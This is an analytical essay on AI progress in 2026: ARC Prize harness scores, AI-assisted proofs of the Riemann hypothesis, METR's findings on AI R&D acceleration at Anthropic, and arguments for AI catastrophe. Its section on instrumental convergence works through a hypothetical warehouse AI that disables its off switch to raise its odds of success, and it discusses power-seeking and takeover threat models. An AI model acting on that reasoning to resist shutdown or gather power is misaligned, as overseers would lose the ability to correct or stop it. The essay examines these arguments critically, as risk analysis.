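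ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Effort made a large difference when Astra had only its notes and almost none when it kept its reasoning. At medium effort, the run that kept its reasoning was also cheaper, at $19,285 compared with $48,090 for the run on the Standard harness, which kept only notes. The most likely explanation is that Astra could work out the games in either case, but on the Standard harness it had to work out the same things repeatedly.

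OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its official score was 7.8 per cent, and OpenAI claimed the model would beat Opus 5 if it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI argued that every benchmark tests the technical setup along with the model. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that it needs one standard setup to compare models fairly. Both points are reasonable. The Standard score is better for ranking models, but the Provider Adapter score is more relevant to whether current systems lead to AGI, because those systems include memory and developers can give a product any memory they like.

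ARC Prize had a good reason to be suspicious of harnesses. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness purpose-built by hand and scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar environment but zero on an unfamiliar one. That harness contained human strategies for the game. The one that took Astra to 99.9 per cent preserves the model's own reasoning and contains no strategy for any game. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, therefore gives the harness too much credit. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do worse, and we wouldn't credit their usual performance to their memory instead of to them.

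The later scores in the table may not all come from the same harness, so better models may not explain all of the rise from 62.7 per cent.

ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", because he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. The result supports his view that generalising well requires explicit rules, but it counts against his view of LLMs, since a neural network produced the rules. Marcus said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

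Enthusiasts face a harder problem with practice, which Chollet's formula takes into account. ARC Prize counts the actions a model takes in a game but not the games it played in training, and some of the virtual environments that developers use for training may resemble ARC Prize's. A person who finished a new game quickly after practising on 100,000 similar ones would deserve less credit than a beginner who did equally well. The scores show that models can now handle these unfamiliar games, but outsiders can't tell how much practice that took unless the companies disclose what they trained on.

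### The mathematics of 2026

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid part of this difficulty, since no training set contains a proof that nobody has found. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an LLM had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Williams is a little more cautious, writing that OpenAI's computer-checked proof appears to have solved it. In October the company released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

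On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and is another Millennium problem. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and whose zeros are the inputs that give a value of zero. The hypothesis is that every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, except for the negative even integers. The positions of the zeros determine how accurately a formula can estimate the number of primes below a given value.

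Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. About five weeks earlier Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said that the problem needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him and notes that the forecast on Metaculus was 2035. But AI had already produced weaker results. Anthropic reported that by August Claude had found a new partial result about the zeros after someone asked it for the whole proof. In October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating called OpenAI's result a colossal shock and the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking", according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

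Alpöge wrote in a four-page note that he planned to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and that he found the right setting to try them on the real problem. Claude then made dozens of advances that astonished him. In one, it chose the length of a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes.

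The account comes from Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and appeared a day after the company's stock-market debut. He used an internal version of Claude, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work to see how much he contributed. Claude did not prove the hypothesis alone. But Alpöge has little reason to exaggerate how far he fell behind in understanding the mathematics, and admitting it has lost him some respect. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand.

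Doubters could reply that Claude only recombined known ideas. The argument is, in Alpöge's words, a descendant of one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, and theta lifts were already familiar. But Tao had said in March that solving the problem would probably take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, and making such a connection is itself a form of recombination. If a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis by recombining known ideas, being restricted to recombination no longer limits it much. The result also goes far beyond the modest generalisation that Marcus said in 2024 LLMs could manage.

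### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for software to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from basic axioms. The kernel applies strict rules, whereas an LLM makes statistical guesses.

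The non-profit that develops Lean certified the proof on 21 November, as did the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library. They used several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, so a bug in one was unlikely to occur in the rest. They also worked from an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a log of the checks. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors and the completed checks found no faults, but a second run through Lean's own kernel was still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

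A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but the statement might not mean what people think it means. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who was 98 or 99 per cent sure of the result before the certification, warned about this. The risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis because people had written the formal statement long before. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that included it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the statement in Mathlib. The check also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions, but not every wider version that Alpöge hopes to prove.

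So we can be about as confident in this proof as in any in mathematics. But a certificate doesn't explain why the theorem is true, and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof doesn't explain this at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. In early December no person fully understood the proof, and the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize, as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. By then Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof by 99.6 per cent, to 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to study.

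On the day Alpöge's proof came out, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician, released an unfinished proof of over 900 pages. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, who supervised his doctorate, considers it credible and says it takes a completely different approach. Mathematicians were still working through Masullo's proof after software had certified Alpöge's.

### Whether mathematics is a special case

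The doubters' best answer is that mathematics suits these systems unusually well because software can check the results, both during and after training. Developers can let a model try a problem many times and throw away the failures.

Suppose a proof takes 1,000 decisions and a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. By the formula LeCun uses, only about one attempt in 23,000 has no mistakes. A checker makes this success rate useful, because 100,000 independent attempts have a 99 per cent chance of including a correct proof, which the checker will find. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to search 100,000 attempts for about four correct proofs. The doubters are therefore right that a checker can make an unreliable system look very capable.

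But a checker can only verify the steps that the model proposes. If the model had chosen at random between two options at each of the 1,000 steps, it would have needed about 10^301 attempts. Lean has existed since 2013, but having a checker was not enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model also has to be good at guessing what will work on a problem nobody has solved, which is the ability LLMs lacked according to the original objection.

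Mathematics has also become easier to check partly because of AI. Earlier projects to put major proofs into Lean needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details (Computational Complexity, 2026), while Alpöge and Claude formalized a vastly longer proof. Models may be able to make other subjects checkable in the same way, but it is harder to see how they would do this where the standard is taste or a client's satisfaction.

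If the doubters are right, models should be much weaker where software can't check the work, and they often are. According to Mowshowitz, the journalist Kelsey Piper has tried to get models to write golden-age detective fiction and finds it very hard to get good prose. METR's judgement tasks and Patel's search for a video editor also suggest this weakness. But Piper says that Google's latest Gemini models are excellent at choosing what matters in the results of an experiment and sometimes suggest follow-ups she hadn't thought of, which also takes judgement. These are a few people's impressions, and nobody can test taste as clearly as Lean can check a proof.

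Marcus's bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, made at the end of 2024, is a fairer test because they fixed its ten tasks in advance. Several, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, can't be checked automatically. Marcus said in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Two now look much closer to being achieved: learning almost any new video game within hours, and turning arbitrary published proofs into a form that software can verify. The doubters would predict progress on these two, because a computer can check the results.

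This leaves the doubters with a narrower claim, that current systems can solve unfamiliar problems when their answers can be tested but remain unreliable elsewhere. Yudkowsky largely agrees and finds this alarming. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, which he thinks includes building better AI.

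## Whether current systems could help build their successors

Much of the work of building AI is writing and testing code, which current systems do unusually well. They could therefore help to produce AGI even if the doubters are right about what these systems lack, because a builder does not need to have the abilities of the thing it builds.

Someone who is unimpressed by AI in general can accept that current systems could help build their successors. *An AI skeptic's case for recursive self-improvement* starts from the modest premise that AI can write short programs, and calls it "scarily plausible" that AI will speed up its own development and may have begun to.

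Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses a stricter definition, which requires a system to design and develop its successor without human intervention. A company whose researchers use each AI model to build a better one might meet the looser definition but not the stricter one.

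The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and called the result an intelligence explosion. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* gives a current version from Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. He says the number of top researchers who produce the biggest advances in AI today is perhaps only in the "double digits". A company with an AI system as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a system that handles the whole cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the new model.

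### When a feedback loop grows and when it fades

Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, and the first generation takes 12 months to produce its successor. If every generation were equally hard to build, the next would take six months and the one after that three. But researchers tend to use up the easy ideas first, so each generation will probably take more work than the last. If it takes d times as much work, the number of months needed for step n is

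12 × (d/2)^(n − 1)

The table shows the result for three values of d.

| Work needed, compared with the previous step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 |

AI improves AI in all three rows, but progress speeds up only in the first. In the third, each system is a better researcher than the one before it but takes longer to produce a successor.

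In the first row, the total never exceeds 48 months however many steps we add, so the formula allows infinitely many generations within four years. This is impossible in practice, because training and testing a model takes time. If a step can't take less than three months, the steps in the first row stop getting shorter at step 6, and research speed then doubles every three months, which would still be extremely fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that earlier work neglected this generation time, and that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite at a fixed date.

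*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares feedback with rising difficulty using a single "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one development cycle to the next. The paper adds that a system can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid even if the number is below 1.

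That last possibility is easy to miss, because the table leaves out the chips and staff that companies keep adding. Suppose these additions alone would raise a model's score by 10 points a year, and every point gained speeds up research enough to bring another half a point. The total is then

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20 points a year

The loop has doubled the pace of progress, from 10 points a year to 20, but it can't keep itself going. If the company stopped adding chips and staff, each round of gains would be half the size of the last. If each point gained leads to r further points, the total is 10 / (1 − r) points a year. That is 50 when r is 0.8, and it has no limit once r reaches 1, so a small increase in r matters much more when r is already high.

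### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best public evidence about whether AI systems are helping to build their successors comes from METR, the organisation that measures time horizons. It examined Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He reports that METR's staff had access to information including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews.

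METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR based this mainly on an index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, which Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

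METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, although it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively puts AI's share at about 80 per cent. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, rather than 1.9 times.

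People are still doing the research, with AI as an assistant. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

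Anthropic's employees think the effect on their own work is far larger. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The second reason alone can account for a large gap. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go only twice as fast, or 2.2 times as fast if that 55 per cent took no time.

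Code output may also overstate how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. In July, Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that this implied more than a doubling of a researcher's effective output under each of several standard economic models. He assumed that each line was as useful and as concise as before, which is doubtful if agents write longer programs for the same purpose. Some of his colleagues disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

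### What outsiders can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The public can therefore see the conclusion and the benchmark trend but has to trust METR on much of the reasoning that connects them, including most of what METR knows about possible bottlenecks.

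McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster, though he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment for such work, but that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. None of this shows that METR was too generous, and it criticised Anthropic's public risk report of August for understating the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that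 the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

The figure of 1.9 also depends on choices that another analyst could reasonably make differently. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. One choice is where to put the breakpoint, the date when a new straight line replaces the old one on the graph. *Over eight months of progress in two* shows how much this mattered in the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview was the newest model on Anthropic's index. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The 4.28 figure compares years of progress with a two-month jump of about eight points.

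Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at released models can see a single jump at Mythos, with the same slope before and after, rather than an acceleration. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, since their scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. But outsiders can't test these models, so the data that best distinguish an acceleration from a one-off gain are the hardest to verify.

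The index may also overstate progress on messier work, because it consists largely of tasks with checkable answers, on which AI does best. Infobae also reports METR's warning that progress in the comparison years may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look faster than it is. METR could also have underestimated the acceleration if automation is still spreading to more research tasks.

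### Evidence that the loop does not yet sustain itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe AI progress as a set of feedback loops and ask how strong each one is. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent better models make researchers 6 per cent more productive, and that 10 per cent more research makes models 5 per cent better. The elasticities are 0.6 and 0.5. Their product is 0.3, so one trip around the loop returns 30 per cent of the initial gain. For acceleration to sustain itself, the feedback must return at least the whole gain.

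They roughly calculate that the loops are not yet that strong but seem to be getting stronger. The paper appeared in September, and its lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR. Their estimate doesn't conflict with the assessment METR published in November, because a weak loop can double the pace of progress. In the simple model above, a loop with r a little under 0.4, well short of 1, would be enough to raise the pace from 1.2 to 1.9 times the old one, provided the loop had contributed nothing before October 2025 and had already had its full effect. Neither this calculation nor a graph of benchmark scores can show that r will stay at that level.

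Mowshowitz is more alarmed by the same evidence. He says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly automates it by the end of that year. Both projections depend on the remaining tasks being automated as quickly as the earlier ones were. Companies have good reason to automate the easiest work first, so the last tenth might take much longer than the first.

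Ramez Naam's comparison of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google supports that caution. If agents are dependable on real assignments for only minutes at a time, as he calculates, people must still check and repair much of their work, which limits how fast research can go. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility by distinguishing narrow abilities from broad ones. AI could become very good at raising scores on tests of AI research without becoming much better at the wider range of work people pay for. Naam's argument concerns the strength of the feedback and does not rule it out, and OpenAI's own results show its agents completing a growing share of longer tasks.

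### Chips, experiments and other limits

Copies of an AI researcher would also need chips to run experiments. Suppose a company has enough chips for 1,000 experiments a month. Replacing 100 researchers with a million AI copies wouldn't give it any more chips, and running the copies would use some of the existing ones. The copies might get more from the remaining chips by choosing better experiments, designing smaller ones or writing more efficient code, but their work wouldn't be ten thousand times as valuable as that of the 100 researchers. Forethought notes that sceptics of an intelligence explosion often focus on hardware for this reason.

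*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues more generally that feedback loops often produce rapid growth until something else runs short. Smartphones improved quickly and sales soared from 2010 until about 2015, when most people who wanted one had one. Evolution improves its own mechanisms, since natural selection acts on mutation rates and mate choice, but it has not accelerated without limit. These examples are a good reason to expect that AI will reach a limit too, but they don't show whether it will do so before or after it passes human ability, which is what matters for AGI.

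METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The finding weakens the claim that a shortage of chips is already holding Anthropic back. But it provides little evidence about what would happen if research became ten times as fast, because no company has yet put that much demand on its chips.

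### How forecasters changed their dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tracks a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

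Both men moved their forecasts by about a year and a half three months after publishing their model. The first reason *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives is a switch to METR's revised set of tasks, which had shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon. Part of the change therefore came from a new way of measuring AI rather than from new AI capabilities. The original model used time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, so it also inherited their problems with long tasks.

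The AI Futures Project's next update again moved its dates earlier, but only slightly. The group said that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident. Other forecasters had larger revisions to make. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

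These revisions all went in the same direction, which counts against the view that enthusiasts postpone their dates as each one approaches. They are still weak evidence about AGI, because the forecasters share much of their data and because a company could dismiss all its software engineers but keep the people who decide what to build.

### Whether faster research would find a different method

METR measured how quickly Anthropic improves models of the kind it already makes. A doubter such as LeCun could accept every number and reply that the company is working twice as fast on the wrong approach. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) questions the usual inference that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI automates AI research. Reed observes that companies which once pursued general intelligence now aim specifically at coding and AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's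 law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

Some of the extra speed should carry over to other methods. LeCun's world models are also neural networks, so the agents that write training code, find bugs and monitor runs for LLMs can do the same for them. Some of the missing abilities are also easy to test for. Catastrophic forgetting, for example, lowers a model's scores on skills it learned earlier, so agents could try thousands of remedies and keep whatever worked.

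Other parts of the search are harder to automate. A new method often starts out worse than a mature one, and an agent that gives each of 10,000 designs an hour of training would discard one that needs a month to overtake the rest. Somebody has to decide which designs should get more chips despite poor early results, and to design tests that reveal whether a system has learned. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models had designed for them. Patel expects AI to overcome these difficulties because so much of AI research consists of raising scores. He may be right about most of the research that companies do now, but that research improves methods they already have.

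Faster work on LLMs is evidence that a different method would also arrive sooner, but how much sooner depends on how much of the search for it AI speeds up. Suppose a doubter thinks the missing idea is 20 years away at the old pace, and AI makes coding and running experiments ten times as fast but doesn't help choose what to try. The wait falls to 11 years if coding and experiments are half of the work, but only to 16.4 years if they are a fifth.

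## The argument that AGI would be catastrophic, premise by premise

Getting to AGI sooner would be good news if AGI were safe. The argument that it would not be safe has five premises:

1. People can build machines far more capable than themselves.
2. They will build them before anyone can align them reliably, that is, make them pursue what their makers or users intend.
3. The machines will pursue goals.
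4. Those goals will differ from what the makers intended.
5. The machines could overpower humanity.

Machines that could overpower humanity might still leave it alone, so the argument also needs a motive. It gets one from instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to stay switched on and gather resources.

None of the premises refers to LLMs, text or neural networks. Someone who thinks AGI needs three more breakthroughs can accept all five premises if they assume somebody will make them. But how AGI is built does affect how likely some of the premises are to be true. The fourth, for example, is less likely if engineers can write down a system's goals exactly than if the system learns them in training.

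### Three versions of the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known early form in *Superintelligence* (2014), three years before Google researchers published the network design that LLMs use. He considered several routes to a superhuman mind, including scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer. He worried most about a single system that gets far enough ahead of everyone else to take control of the world. Many of his examples involve a system that takes its instructions too literally, such as one that is told to make people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent grins.

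In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, published a more cautious version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* His version doesn't require a sudden leap or a single dominant system. He split the argument into six steps and estimated the probability that each would be true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones were.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI with advanced skills that makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
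| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10 per cent. Modest disagreements about the steps change the total a lot. Someone who gave 90 per cent to each of the third, fourth and fifth steps and agreed with him on the rest would get 36 per cent. Yudkowsky objects that, in calculations like this, a writer can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and being slightly too doubtful about each. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

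Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, think catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods and understanding. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a bestseller, according to Singal in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. It differs from Bostrom's book mainly on the fourth premise. Bostrom often imagines programmers who choose the wrong goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can't choose the goal, because they train a neural network by adjusting its weights until it performs well, and nobody can tell by inspecting it what it will end up pursuing.

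They compare this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food because it contained energy, and their descendants invented artificial sweeteners, which have the taste without the energy. Similarly, a system may acquire a preference that matches what it is rewarded for during training but not afterwards. They see little reason to expect a good outcome by luck, because very few of the things a system could end up preferring involve people living well.

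According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Pinker has called Alexander's estimates of the danger "moods with decimal points". That would be a fair description of Carlsmith's numbers too, since he didn't calculate them from data. They still help show where two people disagree. For example, Carlsmith and Yudkowsky both take the danger seriously, but Carlsmith thinks alignment may be manageable and that people may stop misaligned systems before it is too late.

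### Why most goals give reasons to seek survival and resources

Suppose an AI system manages a warehouse and has the single goal of sending every order out on time for the next year. If it keeps running, it has a 90 per cent chance of success. There is also a 20 per cent chance that the managers will switch it off, in which case it fails. Its overall chance of success is then

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

Now suppose the system could disable the switch, but doing so would reduce its chance of success, if left running, from 90 to 89 per cent. Its overall chance would rise from 72 to 89 per cent. A system that chose whatever gave the best chance of success would therefore disable the switch, even though nobody had given it the goal of surviving. The same calculation applies whether its goal is to cure a disease or make paperclips. Bostrom lists other things that are useful for most goals, such as money,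 computing power, better abilities and keeping one's goals from being changed. Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, points out that none of this requires a machine to become conscious or develop a desire for domination.

Turner and colleagues proved a related result for a standard mathematical model of decisions in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple illustration, a system chooses between two doors. The first leads to being switched off, and the second lets it choose among three other outcomes. If we know nothing about the system's goal, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it has a three in four chance of picking the second door. Staying on serves most goals better because it keeps more options open.

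But developers don't choose goals at random, so the proof doesn't show that a trained system will behave like this. The warehouse example also depends on the goal lasting a year. If the system had to send out only one order in the next ten minutes, its chance of being switched off in that time might be 0.01 per cent. Leaving the switch alone would give it an 89.99 per cent chance of success, compared with 89 per cent if it tampered. A system with small, short tasks therefore has much less reason to seek power.

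Clark makes a different objection. When other participants at an alignment seminar argued that reasoning from consequences is inevitable, he replied that he preferred Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules that everyone could follow. A system that obeyed such rules would never do the warehouse sum, so instrumental convergence applies to systems that choose actions mainly by their results, not to all possible minds. But companies are trying to build agents that are good at getting results.

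### Is intelligence a single quantity?

An exchange between Pinker and Scott Alexander centred on the first premise. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. In September 2026 he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that formal debates are "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and called most doom scenarios preposterous. Alexander replied in October, and Pinker published a much longer answer in November.

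Pinker has long denied that intelligence is a single scale. Hanania published an earlier email exchange on the subject in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*. Pinker also argues that any intelligent system is limited by what it knows about the world, which it can learn only by observation and experiment. However clever a machine is, it can't work out how a new drug affects the liver unless somebody tests it.

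Alexander answers the first part with evidence from psychology. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds. He says it also holds for AI models, since the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without specific training in those skills. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason for that to happen just below human ability.

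The correlation between AI models' scores on different tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies train each new model with more computing power and on more kinds of material than the last, so the scores could rise together even if the skills behind them had little to do with each other. The correlation also has large exceptions, such as the model that did well on ARC-AGI-2 but failed almost completely on ARC-AGI-3.

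But the argument for doom doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because a machine that was poor at fiction and brilliant at planning, persuasion, biology and hacking would be dangerous enough. Pinker's objection does count against assuming that a system that proves hard theorems must also be good at politics. The doomers have to show that machines will become superhuman at the skills that bring power, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 are only indirect evidence of that.

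The need for experiments limits some skills far more than others. A million copies of an AI scientist would still have to wait for cells to grow. An agent looking for flaws in software can run its experiments on a computer in seconds, and an AI can learn a great deal about people from existing text. Pinker's limit would slow down a machine that needed new physics or new medicine to take over, but not one that needed only money, allies and passwords.

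A smaller gap remains, because AGI would match people, while the first premise is that machines will be far more capable than people. Recursive self-improvement could close this gap, and so could running many copies of an AGI. Ten million copies of a competent official, all working day and night and sharing what they learn, would be far more capable than any government department, even if no copy was cleverer than a person.

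IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险* reports that Pinker admits he underestimated how capable LLMs would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly restrained agents seriously. Robbins, in a mock verdict on the exchange written in the voice of Ayn Rand, observes that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate but not ban it.

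### Slow adoption and the second premise

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people will have time to learn how to control AI. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Fast progress in inventing methods doesn't produce fast adoption. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign whole buildings and retrain their workers.

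Adoption is especially slow where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Failures like this make organisations careful, so on this view a system has to succeed at minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones. A system that took its instructions as literally as the paperclip maximiser would fail long before it ran a factory. Williams counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, because his argument is about the speed of change and he accepts that AI will keep improving.

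AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so the most capable systems run there first, though hospitals may well be slow to adopt them. The research described in the last section depends on agents with access to code and chips, and a company can let an agent work on the next model without persuading a hospital board. The history of electric motors is therefore weak evidence about the setting that most worries the doomers.

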